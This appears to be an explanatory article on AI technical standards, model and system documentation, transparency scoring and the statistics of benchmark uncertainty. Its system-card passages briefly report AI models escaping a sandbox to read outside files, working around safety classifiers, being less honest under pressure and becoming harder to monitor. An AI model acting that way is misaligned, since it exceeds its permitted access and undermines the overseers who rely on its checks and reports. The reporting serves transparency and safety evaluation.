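# Technical and professional standards for AI: how they work and how they shape practice before legislation

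## What a standard is and who writes AI standards

Technical and professional standards for AI are documents on how to build, test, document, secure and report on AI systems. Engineers, companies, civil servants and academics write them, and following them is usually voluntary. They matter because legislatures have been slow to write detailed rules for AI, and companies needed guidance in the meantime. Lawyers call such norms soft law because they set expectations that no authority can directly enforce. Some gain legal force later, when a statute refers to them or a buyer writes them into a contract.

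A standard is usually defined as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This definition comes from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies that publish international technical standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, adopts it. Consensus here means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so it does not require unanimity. The definition does not require a standard to be binding or precise, or to contain a test that anyone could fail.

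People also use "standard" for texts that do not meet this definition. A government framework is published guidance that organises a task without setting requirements that an auditor could certify. The best-known example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST took public comments on it but decided the text itself. An industry specification is a format or protocol that a group of companies agrees on so that their products work together, such as the one that Adobe, Microsoft and others maintain for recording where an image came from. Companies follow it because other firms' software cannot read their files if they don't. A professional code, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics, applies to people instead of products, and the association can expel a member who breaks it.

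These categories overlap. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, drew on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and put NIST's framework in the same class as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The grouping is fair in terms of content, because both concern how an organisation runs its processes, but the legal and commercial difference is large. An auditor can check the "shall" sentences in ISO/IEC 42001 one by one, and a company can be certified to it, whereas no one can be certified to the NIST framework.

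### The bodies and their money

Six organisations write many of the standards for AI. SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, and JTC 21 is its European counterpart, which drafts the harmonised standards meant to support the EU AI Act. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association with its own standards arm. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, includes AI security in its work, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards for web pages. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce.

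| Body | Who sits on it | Who pays | Cost to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Delegations from national standards bodies, one vote per country | Members' dues, sales of standards, the experts' employers | Mostly paid |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Delegations from European national standards bodies | As above, plus the European Commission | Mostly paid |
| IEEE | Individual engineers or, in some groups, companies | Membership fees, sales, the experts' employers | Free for many AI ethics standards, otherwise mostly paid |
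| ETSI | Companies, ministries, universities and others as direct members | Members' dues | Free |
| W3C | Member organisations, staff and invited experts | Members' dues, which vary with revenue | Free |
| NIST | Federal staff, with public comment | US Congress | Free |

Employers, rather than standards bodies, pay almost all of the people who draft standards, giving engineers and policy specialists time to attend meetings over several years. A large technology company can keep people on every relevant working group, while a charity or a small firm may struggle to cover one. The rule of one vote per country only partly offsets this advantage, because the experts in a national delegation often come from industry too, and a multinational can have employees in several delegations at once.

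### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 shows how the international route works. A national standards body or a committee proposes a new project, and the countries that participate in SC 42 vote on it, normally over twelve weeks. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of those voting, and at least five countries must each promise to supply an expert. A working group then writes successive drafts, which takes most of the time. When the group thinks the text is ready, it sends a committee draft to the national bodies, which have at least eight weeks to comment. The working group must deal with each comment.

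The countries then hold their first formal vote, a twelve-week ballot on the enquiry draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final draft then goes to an eight-week yes-or-no vote, when nobody can make technical changes. The committee can skip this last vote if the enquiry draft passed and needed no technical changes. ISO reviews the standard at least every five years after publication.

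At these lengths, the voting and comment periods alone add up to 40 weeks, and the whole process usually takes about three years. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. On a three-year schedule, work on a standard published that month would have begun in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

Developers release new AI models faster than committees write standards. A three-year standards project begun in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would have finished in March 2026. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1 and o3, and GPT-5. Lane accepts that AI standards will often trail deployment, particularly for generative AI. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* quotes David Bell, standards policy director at the British Standards Institution, as saying at a 2026 summit, "AI is testing the system like nothing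 else ever has."

A slow committee has good reason to avoid standards that depend on a particular technique, which may be obsolete by the final vote. The ways companies assign responsibility and keep records change much more slowly. This is probably part of the reason AI standards focus far more on organisations than on models.

### Managing, making and measuring

Bicycle helmets can illustrate three kinds of standard. A product standard sets how much impact a helmet must absorb. A measurement standard specifies how to drop the helmet, onto what surface and with which sensor inside, so that two laboratories testing the same helmet get the same number. A management-system standard covers how the factory is run, including who handles complaints, how staff trace a faulty batch and how often managers review the results, but a factory could do all of this well and still make a mediocre helmet.

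ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It has the same skeleton as ISO's older standards for quality and information security, which makes it easier for a company that already follows those to add it. The company has to:

- define which of its activities the system covers and whose interests they affect
- obtain a policy and a commitment from top management
- assess the risks of its AI systems, and their impact on individuals and society
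- provide trained people and keep documents
- carry out its plans, audit itself and correct what went wrong

An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The company has to justify every control it leaves out. The standard sets no accuracy threshold or maximum error rate. An auditor who certifies a company is therefore vouching for its processes, not telling buyers how good a model is.

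The NIST framework also deals with process. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST splits into categories and subcategories. Govern applies throughout the organisation and covers who answers for AI risk, what the policies are and how much risk is acceptable. The other three can apply to a specific system at a specific stage of its lifecycle.

Suppose a bank is considering buying a model to screen loan applications. Under Map, the bank works out what the model is for, whom it could harm and what other systems depend on it. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's handbook, places this step before anyone builds or buys the system. Under Measure, the bank tests the model, for instance by comparing its errors across groups of applicants and checking whether its accuracy drifts over time.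 Under Manage, it ranks the risks it has found and decides which to fix and which to accept, or drops the purchase. If it buys the model, it keeps monitoring it in use.

The framework bases all of this on seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The bank still has to choose its own tests and pass marks for each, so two banks could follow the framework carefully, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair.

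Measurement standards would narrow that gap, but few exist. Lane quotes NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, according to which "relatively few" SC 42 projects had been about measurement. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. Schiff points to two ISO/IEC documents that come closer to addressing performance, one on testing the robustness of neural networks and one on assessing bias, but notes that they often don't set numerical thresholds. Both are technical reports, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements. At the summit that White covered, OECD economist Luis Aranda also complained that standards describe the goal but "don't tell you how to measure good."

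Schiff's account of the trade-off helps explain the imbalance. A standard that sets outcomes lets companies choose how to achieve them, but it is hard to audit and easy to game. Procedures are easier to check, but a company may comply on paper and change nothing. Another obstacle for AI is that researchers often disagree about what a given test measures, and a committee cannot settle that disagreement by vote.

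### New names at NIST

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term in December. But by October NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026).

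A change in who runs the centre could matter more than its name. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by the news site The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Companies and foreign governments use NIST's documents partly because they regard the institute as a technical body at some distance from politics, and a move like this would bring it closer to politics.

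The framework is changing its name too. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, to succeed version 1.0 of the AI framework. The new diagram still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so a company that already organizes its work under those four headings should be able to keep doing so. The comments may change the text.

### For and against

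Supporters of voluntary standards point to speed, expertise and international reach. The record on speed is mixed. NIST asked for public input on its framework in July 2021 (*AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, 2021) and published version 1.0 eighteen months later, in January 2023. The EU AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force, about as long as an ordinary ISO standard. So a government framework can be much faster than a statute, but a consensus standard may not be faster at all. The argument from expertise is stronger. Legislators rarely settle technical details themselves. Schiff cites an analysis of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, which found that more than 99% gave meaningful responsibility to agencies. Unlike private standards bodies, however, agencies answer to elected officials. An ISO standard also has the same text in every country, whereas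 a statute applies only within its own jurisdiction. Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the OECD warned at the summit that fragmented rules would raise compliance costs and hinder companies from deploying systems across borders. Lane reports that there is no shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation or public trust, so the size of these effects is unknown.

Critics worry first about capture. When a legislature leaves the meaning of "fair" or "safe" to a standards committee, the decision passes from people whom voters can remove to what Schiff calls relatively opaque and sometimes captured technical bodies, and the companies that will have to follow the text often employ the people drafting it. Governments can also misuse standards as trade barriers to protect a home market, as Lane notes. A second complaint is vagueness, which arises partly because drafts tend to lose their most precise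 requirements over several rounds of national comments, while a requirement to "consider" fairness meets no objection. A third is price. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a bank but a nuisance for a student, a journalist or a small charity that wants to check what a certified company has promised to do. Price is the easiest of the three complaints to fix, since ETSI, W3C and NIST already give their documents away, but ISO and its national members would have to replace the income from sales.

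## Documenting models, datasets and systems

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model comes from documents its developer wrote. Datasheets describe datasets, model cards describe models, suppliers' fact sheets describe products on sale, and system cards describe a model together with the safeguards and tools around it. Researchers proposed the original formats in papers, without approval from a standards body, and a few companies tried them out before others copied them.

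### What goes into each document

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where a manufacturer supplies each component with a sheet of its operating limits. Engineers were training models on datasets whose origins they often didn't know. The proposal has more than 50 questions for the people who build a dataset, in seven groups:

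- Motivation: who made the dataset, who paid and what it was for
- Composition: what each record represents, how many there are, what is missing and whether anyone could identify the people in it
- Collection: how and when the team gathered the data, what it paid the workers and whether the people described gave consent
- Preprocessing: how the team cleaned and labelled the data, and whether it kept the raw version
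- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it
- Distribution: who can get it and under what licence
- Maintenance: who hosts it, corrects errors and handles requests for deletion

Some of these questions are uncomfortable to answer. For example, a team that scraped photographs from the web has to state that it did not ask the people in them for permission.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, posted their proposal for model cards later in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Each card would be one or two pages long, with nine fields. "Model details" gives the developer, version, date and licence. "Intended use" lists the users and tasks the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against. "Factors" covers anything that might change performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera, and "metrics" lists the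 error rates the developer chose and why. Separate fields describe the evaluation data and the training data. "Quantitative analyses" gives the results, and the last two fields cover ethical considerations and caveats.

Importantly, developers break the results down by factors such as age and gender. In one worked example, researchers found that when a model labelled a person in a photograph as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

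IBM researchers proposed fact sheets in the same period. They modelled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares that its own product meets a standard. A fact sheet covers a whole service, which may combine several models, and has fields for purpose, performance, safety, security and the history of the data and models. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023, adapted the idea for public buyers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the coalition's AI FactSheet as 23 open-ended questions. Vendors explain what the system does, the data behind it, how they measure performance and the results, any independent evaluations, the conditions in which the system performs poorly, and how they manage bias.

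System cards are much longer and have no agreed template. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is generally available with extra safeguards, and Mythos is available to vetted users with looser ones.

| Part of the card | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, which versions Anthropic tested |
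| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, and attacks through instructions hidden in what the model reads |
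| Alignment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work and other benchmarks |

### How a proposal became a habit

Google and OpenAI published early model cards in 2019, but the design of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, probably did more to spread the format. The model card is the file visitors see first when they open a model's page on the site, and the page is blank if the developer doesn't write one. Hugging Face also offers a template, and it uses a block of labels at the top of the file to determine which searches return the model.

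The leading laboratories moved to system cards as their models became products. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by 2025 journalists and researchers treated a major release without a card as news. No law required these cards. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk-management initiatives as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. California's SB 53, for example, now requires transparency reports from large developers.

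Nobody had set when a model card was due or which models needed one, an obvious weakness in the practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. People were already using all three models, and each company had applied its own definition of which releases needed a card.

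### What a reader learns from a current card

Anthropic's card includes findings that reflect badly on its model. The company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. In its own use of the model, Anthropic also found rare cases of it working around safety classifiers. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra likewise reports that the model's monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can tell what it is doing, fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

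The card describes the training data in far less detail, covering both the data and the training process on one page. Anthropic used "a proprietary mix" of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates, filtered the material and set a cutoff of June 2026. The page names no dataset and gives no sizes or proportions, so a researcher could not fill in most of Gebru's datasheet from the card. The table of contents has no heading for the number of parameters, the architecture, the computing power used for training or the energy use. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a deeplearning.ai newsletter, listed much the same gaps for the previous version, Fable 5.

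Readers can check only part of the card. Anyone willing to pay can rerun public benchmarks on Fable 5.1, and website owners can check their server logs to see whether Anthropic's crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, some of them on versions the public cannot use, including one without safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around its controls in under 0.01% of monitored completions, which outsiders cannot verify because only Anthropic has the logs.

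Another difficulty is that a card can report a test result without stating the pass mark. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, reviewed the next one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it. He also found no meaningful differences between the section on training and those in earlier cards.

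### Why documents drift from the running system

Cards sometimes need revision after publication, either to correct mistakes or because the system has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and a day later the company removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. It also corrected its summary of an outside evaluator's findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company rewrote its description of one group of safeguards because the safeguards themselves had changed. According to the changelog, a triggered safeguard now hands the request over to an Opus model.

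A card describes a system at one point in time, but many parts of a deployed system can change while the model stays the same. The operator can edit the standing instructions, add documents for the model to search or loosen a filter. In the September card, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A customer who builds a product on the same model with different instructions therefore can't assume that the published result applies to that product.

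*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on credit. The company assesses it at launch. Three weeks later, engineers rebuild the document collection it searches, and its rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. Because the model has not changed, nobody orders a new assessment, and the documentation still lists the 4% rate.

Machine-readable documentation is an attempt to fix this. The simplest kind is a set of labelled fields that software can search, like the block at the top of a Hugging Face card. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, provides similar fields for datasets. These fields make it easy to find every model with a given licence, but they go out of date just as prose does. Paul and Nandy went further and wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks, based on the EU AI Act, that run before deployment and while the system is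 in use. One check compares a digital fingerprint of the document collection with the fingerprint from the last assessment and requires a reassessment if they differ. For some changes, the software retests the system within four hours, and others also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours.

In a trial on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator, the checks found everything that a manual audit by experts had found, including three violations that could have led to penalties, and cut the labour of auditing by roughly 75%. The trial was small, but it suggests that software can do much of the routine work of keeping records current.

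It can't supply information a company has withheld. One check confirms that the supplier of the underlying model has published a summary of its training data in a readable format, but a vague or false summary would pass. Somebody also has to choose the thresholds. The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, and Paul and Nandy derive a number from the provider's baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art. They require the provider to declare and justify the number, so an auditor can at least object to it.

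### Counting what companies disclose

In the largest study of model cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards collected from Hugging Face in 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had something in the section on training, but only about 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. Most authors therefore explained how they had made the model but not how well it worked, although reporting performance was the main purpose of Mitchell's proposal. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were missing or sparse, and found a moderate association with higher downloads.

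Large companies have more staff for this kind of work, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored them since 2023. A team from Stanford, Princeton and MIT checks each company against 100 indicators, from the sources of its training data to its whistleblower policy, and gives a point for each one the company satisfies.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Who gathered the information |
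|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | The companies for seven, the researchers for six |

The drop in the last row may partly reflect a change in the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a deterioration, but of the 100 indicators that year, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Several of the revised ones were deliberately stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

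Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into responding. Companies could reply to their initial scores, and the average final score was almost ten points higher. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the researchers in 2025, so Anthropic's drop of five points may mean very little. Meta's drop of 29 points is harder to excuse, because it submitted a report in both years. Some companies also clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

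The fall in participation doesn't depend on the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

The gaps are much the same as those in Anthropic's card. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points (27%) for data, computing power and other inputs, but just under half of the points on the model itself and on its use after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three of the 34. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, don't necessarily document its training data either. Mozilla's *The State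 of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn points by clearly describing bad practices. For some indicators, it can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

### What vendors write for public buyers

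Public procurement is a good test of documentation because officials have to use it to make a decision. Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, then resolved their disagreements.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One wrote only that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. On performance, 21 gave no results, though most of them named a measure, such as accuracy. Vendors that gave a figure tended to write something like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None of them had used a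 public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the evaluation or compare products.

The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, which vendors see as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training data. Some buyers didn't press them, including one official who was interested only in how the AI solved the problem.

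None of the vendors interviewed for the study had more than 200 employees, and a company with a large legal department might answer differently. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition while they were studying it, which gave them good access but may have made them kinder to the FactSheet than an outsider would be. They defend the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, and one privacy specialist told them that a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

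### Does disclosure discipline developers?

Those who think it does argue that a company that has to publish an error rate must first measure it, and will then want to lower it before its rivals and the newspapers see it. There is some evidence for this. Every company scored in both of the first two editions of the transparency index published something new between them. Companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to do so. Critics can also use published cards as evidence. Mowshowitz used the card for Mythos 5.2, along with an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, to dispute the company's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

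The FactSheets are evidence against it, since vendors who were asked 23 direct questions mostly answered the ones that helped them sell. I think the difference is mainly in the readers.

Experts examine a leading laboratory's system card within days of its release. The official who had no interest in how the AI worked was a finance specialist in a small city, and a reader like that is unlikely to find problems in a vendor's documentation.

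Expert readers have not obtained everything, though. For example, some fields on training data are blank. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain nothing from a high one.

Stanford CRFM found that the four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on data and other inputs as the rest. All four had written their own reports, which helps, but so had Google, Meta and OpenAI, which scored far lower overall than the top three. The reason may be that business customers often ask questions before they sign a contract, although four companies are too few to be sure. IBM, one of the four, scored 95 and satisfied six indicators that no other company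 did. Its Granite models don't compete at the frontier, so it had fewer secrets to protect, but its score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the index's questions.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that public buyers treat a FactSheet as a list of things to follow up, and add pilots, system tests or independent audits before relying on a product. Even a city without an engineer can ask a vendor that claims "90% response accuracy" what it tested and who marked the answers.

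## Designing evaluations and reporting their uncertainty

In early 2026, NIST published two voluntary guidance documents on the tests that produce figures such as "90% response accuracy". AI 800-2 covers how to plan, run and report an automated benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software scores. AI 800-3 covers the statistics, especially how far a score might be off by chance.

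### From objective to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU built on the draft anyway. Their guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), still linked to it in July.

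The draft has three stages: setting the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefits. The evaluator first writes down what the test is for and exactly what it should measure, such as how often the chatbot tells a resident the correct amount, and only then looks for a benchmark. A public test of legal reasoning might be relevant, but someone has to argue for the connection. In the NIST blog post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give a common example of the mismatch, in which people claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured how often it answered maths problems correctly.

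The choice of objective matters even more for safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it does the right thing. A tester who asks a model about a drug dose has to decide in advance what counts as a good answer, since a user asking the same question may be a careful parent or someone at risk.

At the second stage, the evaluator sets the protocol, which includes the wording of the prompts, the number of tries at each question and the method of marking. NIST's design principles are comparability between models, resemblance to real use, control of costs and getting the model's best performance where the objective requires it. These can conflict. For example, using identical prompts can make some models look weaker than they are, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. The international network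 resolves this by always marking every model's answers in the same way, but letting the prompts vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who adjust prompts between runs should record each change and its effect.

They then run the test, track the results and look for bugs. For instance, the city's marking software might reject "$1,200" because the answer key has "1200".

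The last stage covers statistics, data sharing and the wording of claims. NIST suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and treats releasing transcripts, the full record of what the model did, as an emerging practice. It also wants evaluators to limit their claims to what the test supports. The city could report that the chatbot gave the correct amount in 90% of 200 typical cases, but not that it "understands housing law".

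AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, but NIST has begun to address other kinds of test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around one organisation's needs, with comments due by October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November and discusses a draft on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

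### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software normally picks each word partly at random. Its score can therefore change when someone reruns the test. The score would also change if the test's writers had chosen other questions on the same subject. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures to separate these effects. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

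An evaluator can use the average score as the estimate of either, but the uncertainty is different. Suppose a test has n questions and the model tries each one K times. On every question the model has some underlying chance of success. B is the variance of those chances between questions. W is the average variance within a question, which is zero if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true value, is then:

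- for benchmark accuracy, √(W/nK)
- for generalized accuracy, √(B/n + W/nK)

B drops out of the first formula because the questions are fixed, so only the model's answers vary by chance. Estimates of generalized accuracy also vary with which questions happened to be chosen for the test.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, about the size of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model always gets 116 of them right, always gets 36 wrong and has an even chance on the other 48. Its true score is therefore 70%, W is 0.06 and B is 0.15. If the model tries each question five times, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(0.06/1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. For generalized accuracy it is √(0.15/200 + 0.06/1,000), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice the standard error on either side, so the evaluator could report either 70% plus or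 minus 1.5 points or 70% plus or minus 5.6. Both are correct, but a reader can't tell which one an unlabelled error bar shows.

The same formulas show how to spend a testing budget. With B and W as above, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Questions | Tries at each | Answers to pay for | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
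| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Asking a model the same 200 questions 50 times each costs ten times as much as asking them five times each, and barely improves the estimate of generalized accuracy. Asking 1,000 different questions once each produces the same number of answers as asking 200 questions five times each, but halves the error. However, somebody has to write the extra 800 questions, which in a specialist field may cost far more than running the model.

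AI 800-3 compares three ways of calculating these intervals. The simple average method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. With one try per question in the invented test, this gives 3.2 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but nearly twice as large as it should be for benchmark accuracy. The regression-free estimate also starts from the average, but uses repeated tries to separate W from B, as in the formulas above. An evaluator who runs each question only once can't do this, because a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model always gets the question wrong or only sometimes. The third method, the generalized linear mixed model, needs more explanation and is covered after the simpler problem of comparing two scores.

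### When is a three-point lead real?

Suppose a rival model scores 73% on the same 200 questions, with five tries at each and roughly the same B and W. If the evaluator treats the two samples as independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score, or 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.0 for generalized accuracy. By the usual 5% convention, a gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.1 points on the first measure and 7.9 on the second. The three-point lead is therefore significant for these 200 questions but well short of significant for similar questions, which are normally what a buyer wants to know about.

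But the samples aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and averages the differences, much of the variation between questions cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' chances of success across the questions, the standard error of the gap in generalized accuracy becomes √(2B(1−ρ)/n + 2W/nK).

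At a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.9 points and the lead is still not significant. The lead becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.92, and by 0.95 the figure has fallen to 1.4 points. Two versions of one model might be that similar, but models from different companies are less likely to be. Pairing changes nothing for benchmark accuracy, because the formula for it never included the variation between questions.

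Pairing takes little effort and needs no new data, but it requires results for individual questions. If a company publishes only its average, outsiders can't make the comparison, which is a good practical reason for NIST's advice to share more than the average.

### What the mixed model adds

A generalized linear mixed model jointly estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest relative of this method, the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A language model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Truong and colleagues use the difficulties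 to pick the most informative questions for each language model, so they need fewer questions.

A mixed model adds an assumption about the questions as a group, typically that their difficulties follow a bell curve. The evaluator can then calculate generalized accuracy, which is how an AI model of a given ability would do across the whole curve, including on questions nobody has written yet. The interval will be narrower than the regression-free one if the assumption is roughly right, but the estimate or its interval may be misleading if the assumption is badly wrong. The method offers some ways to check the assumption.

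NIST applied these methods to 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the findings, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. As in the invented example, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

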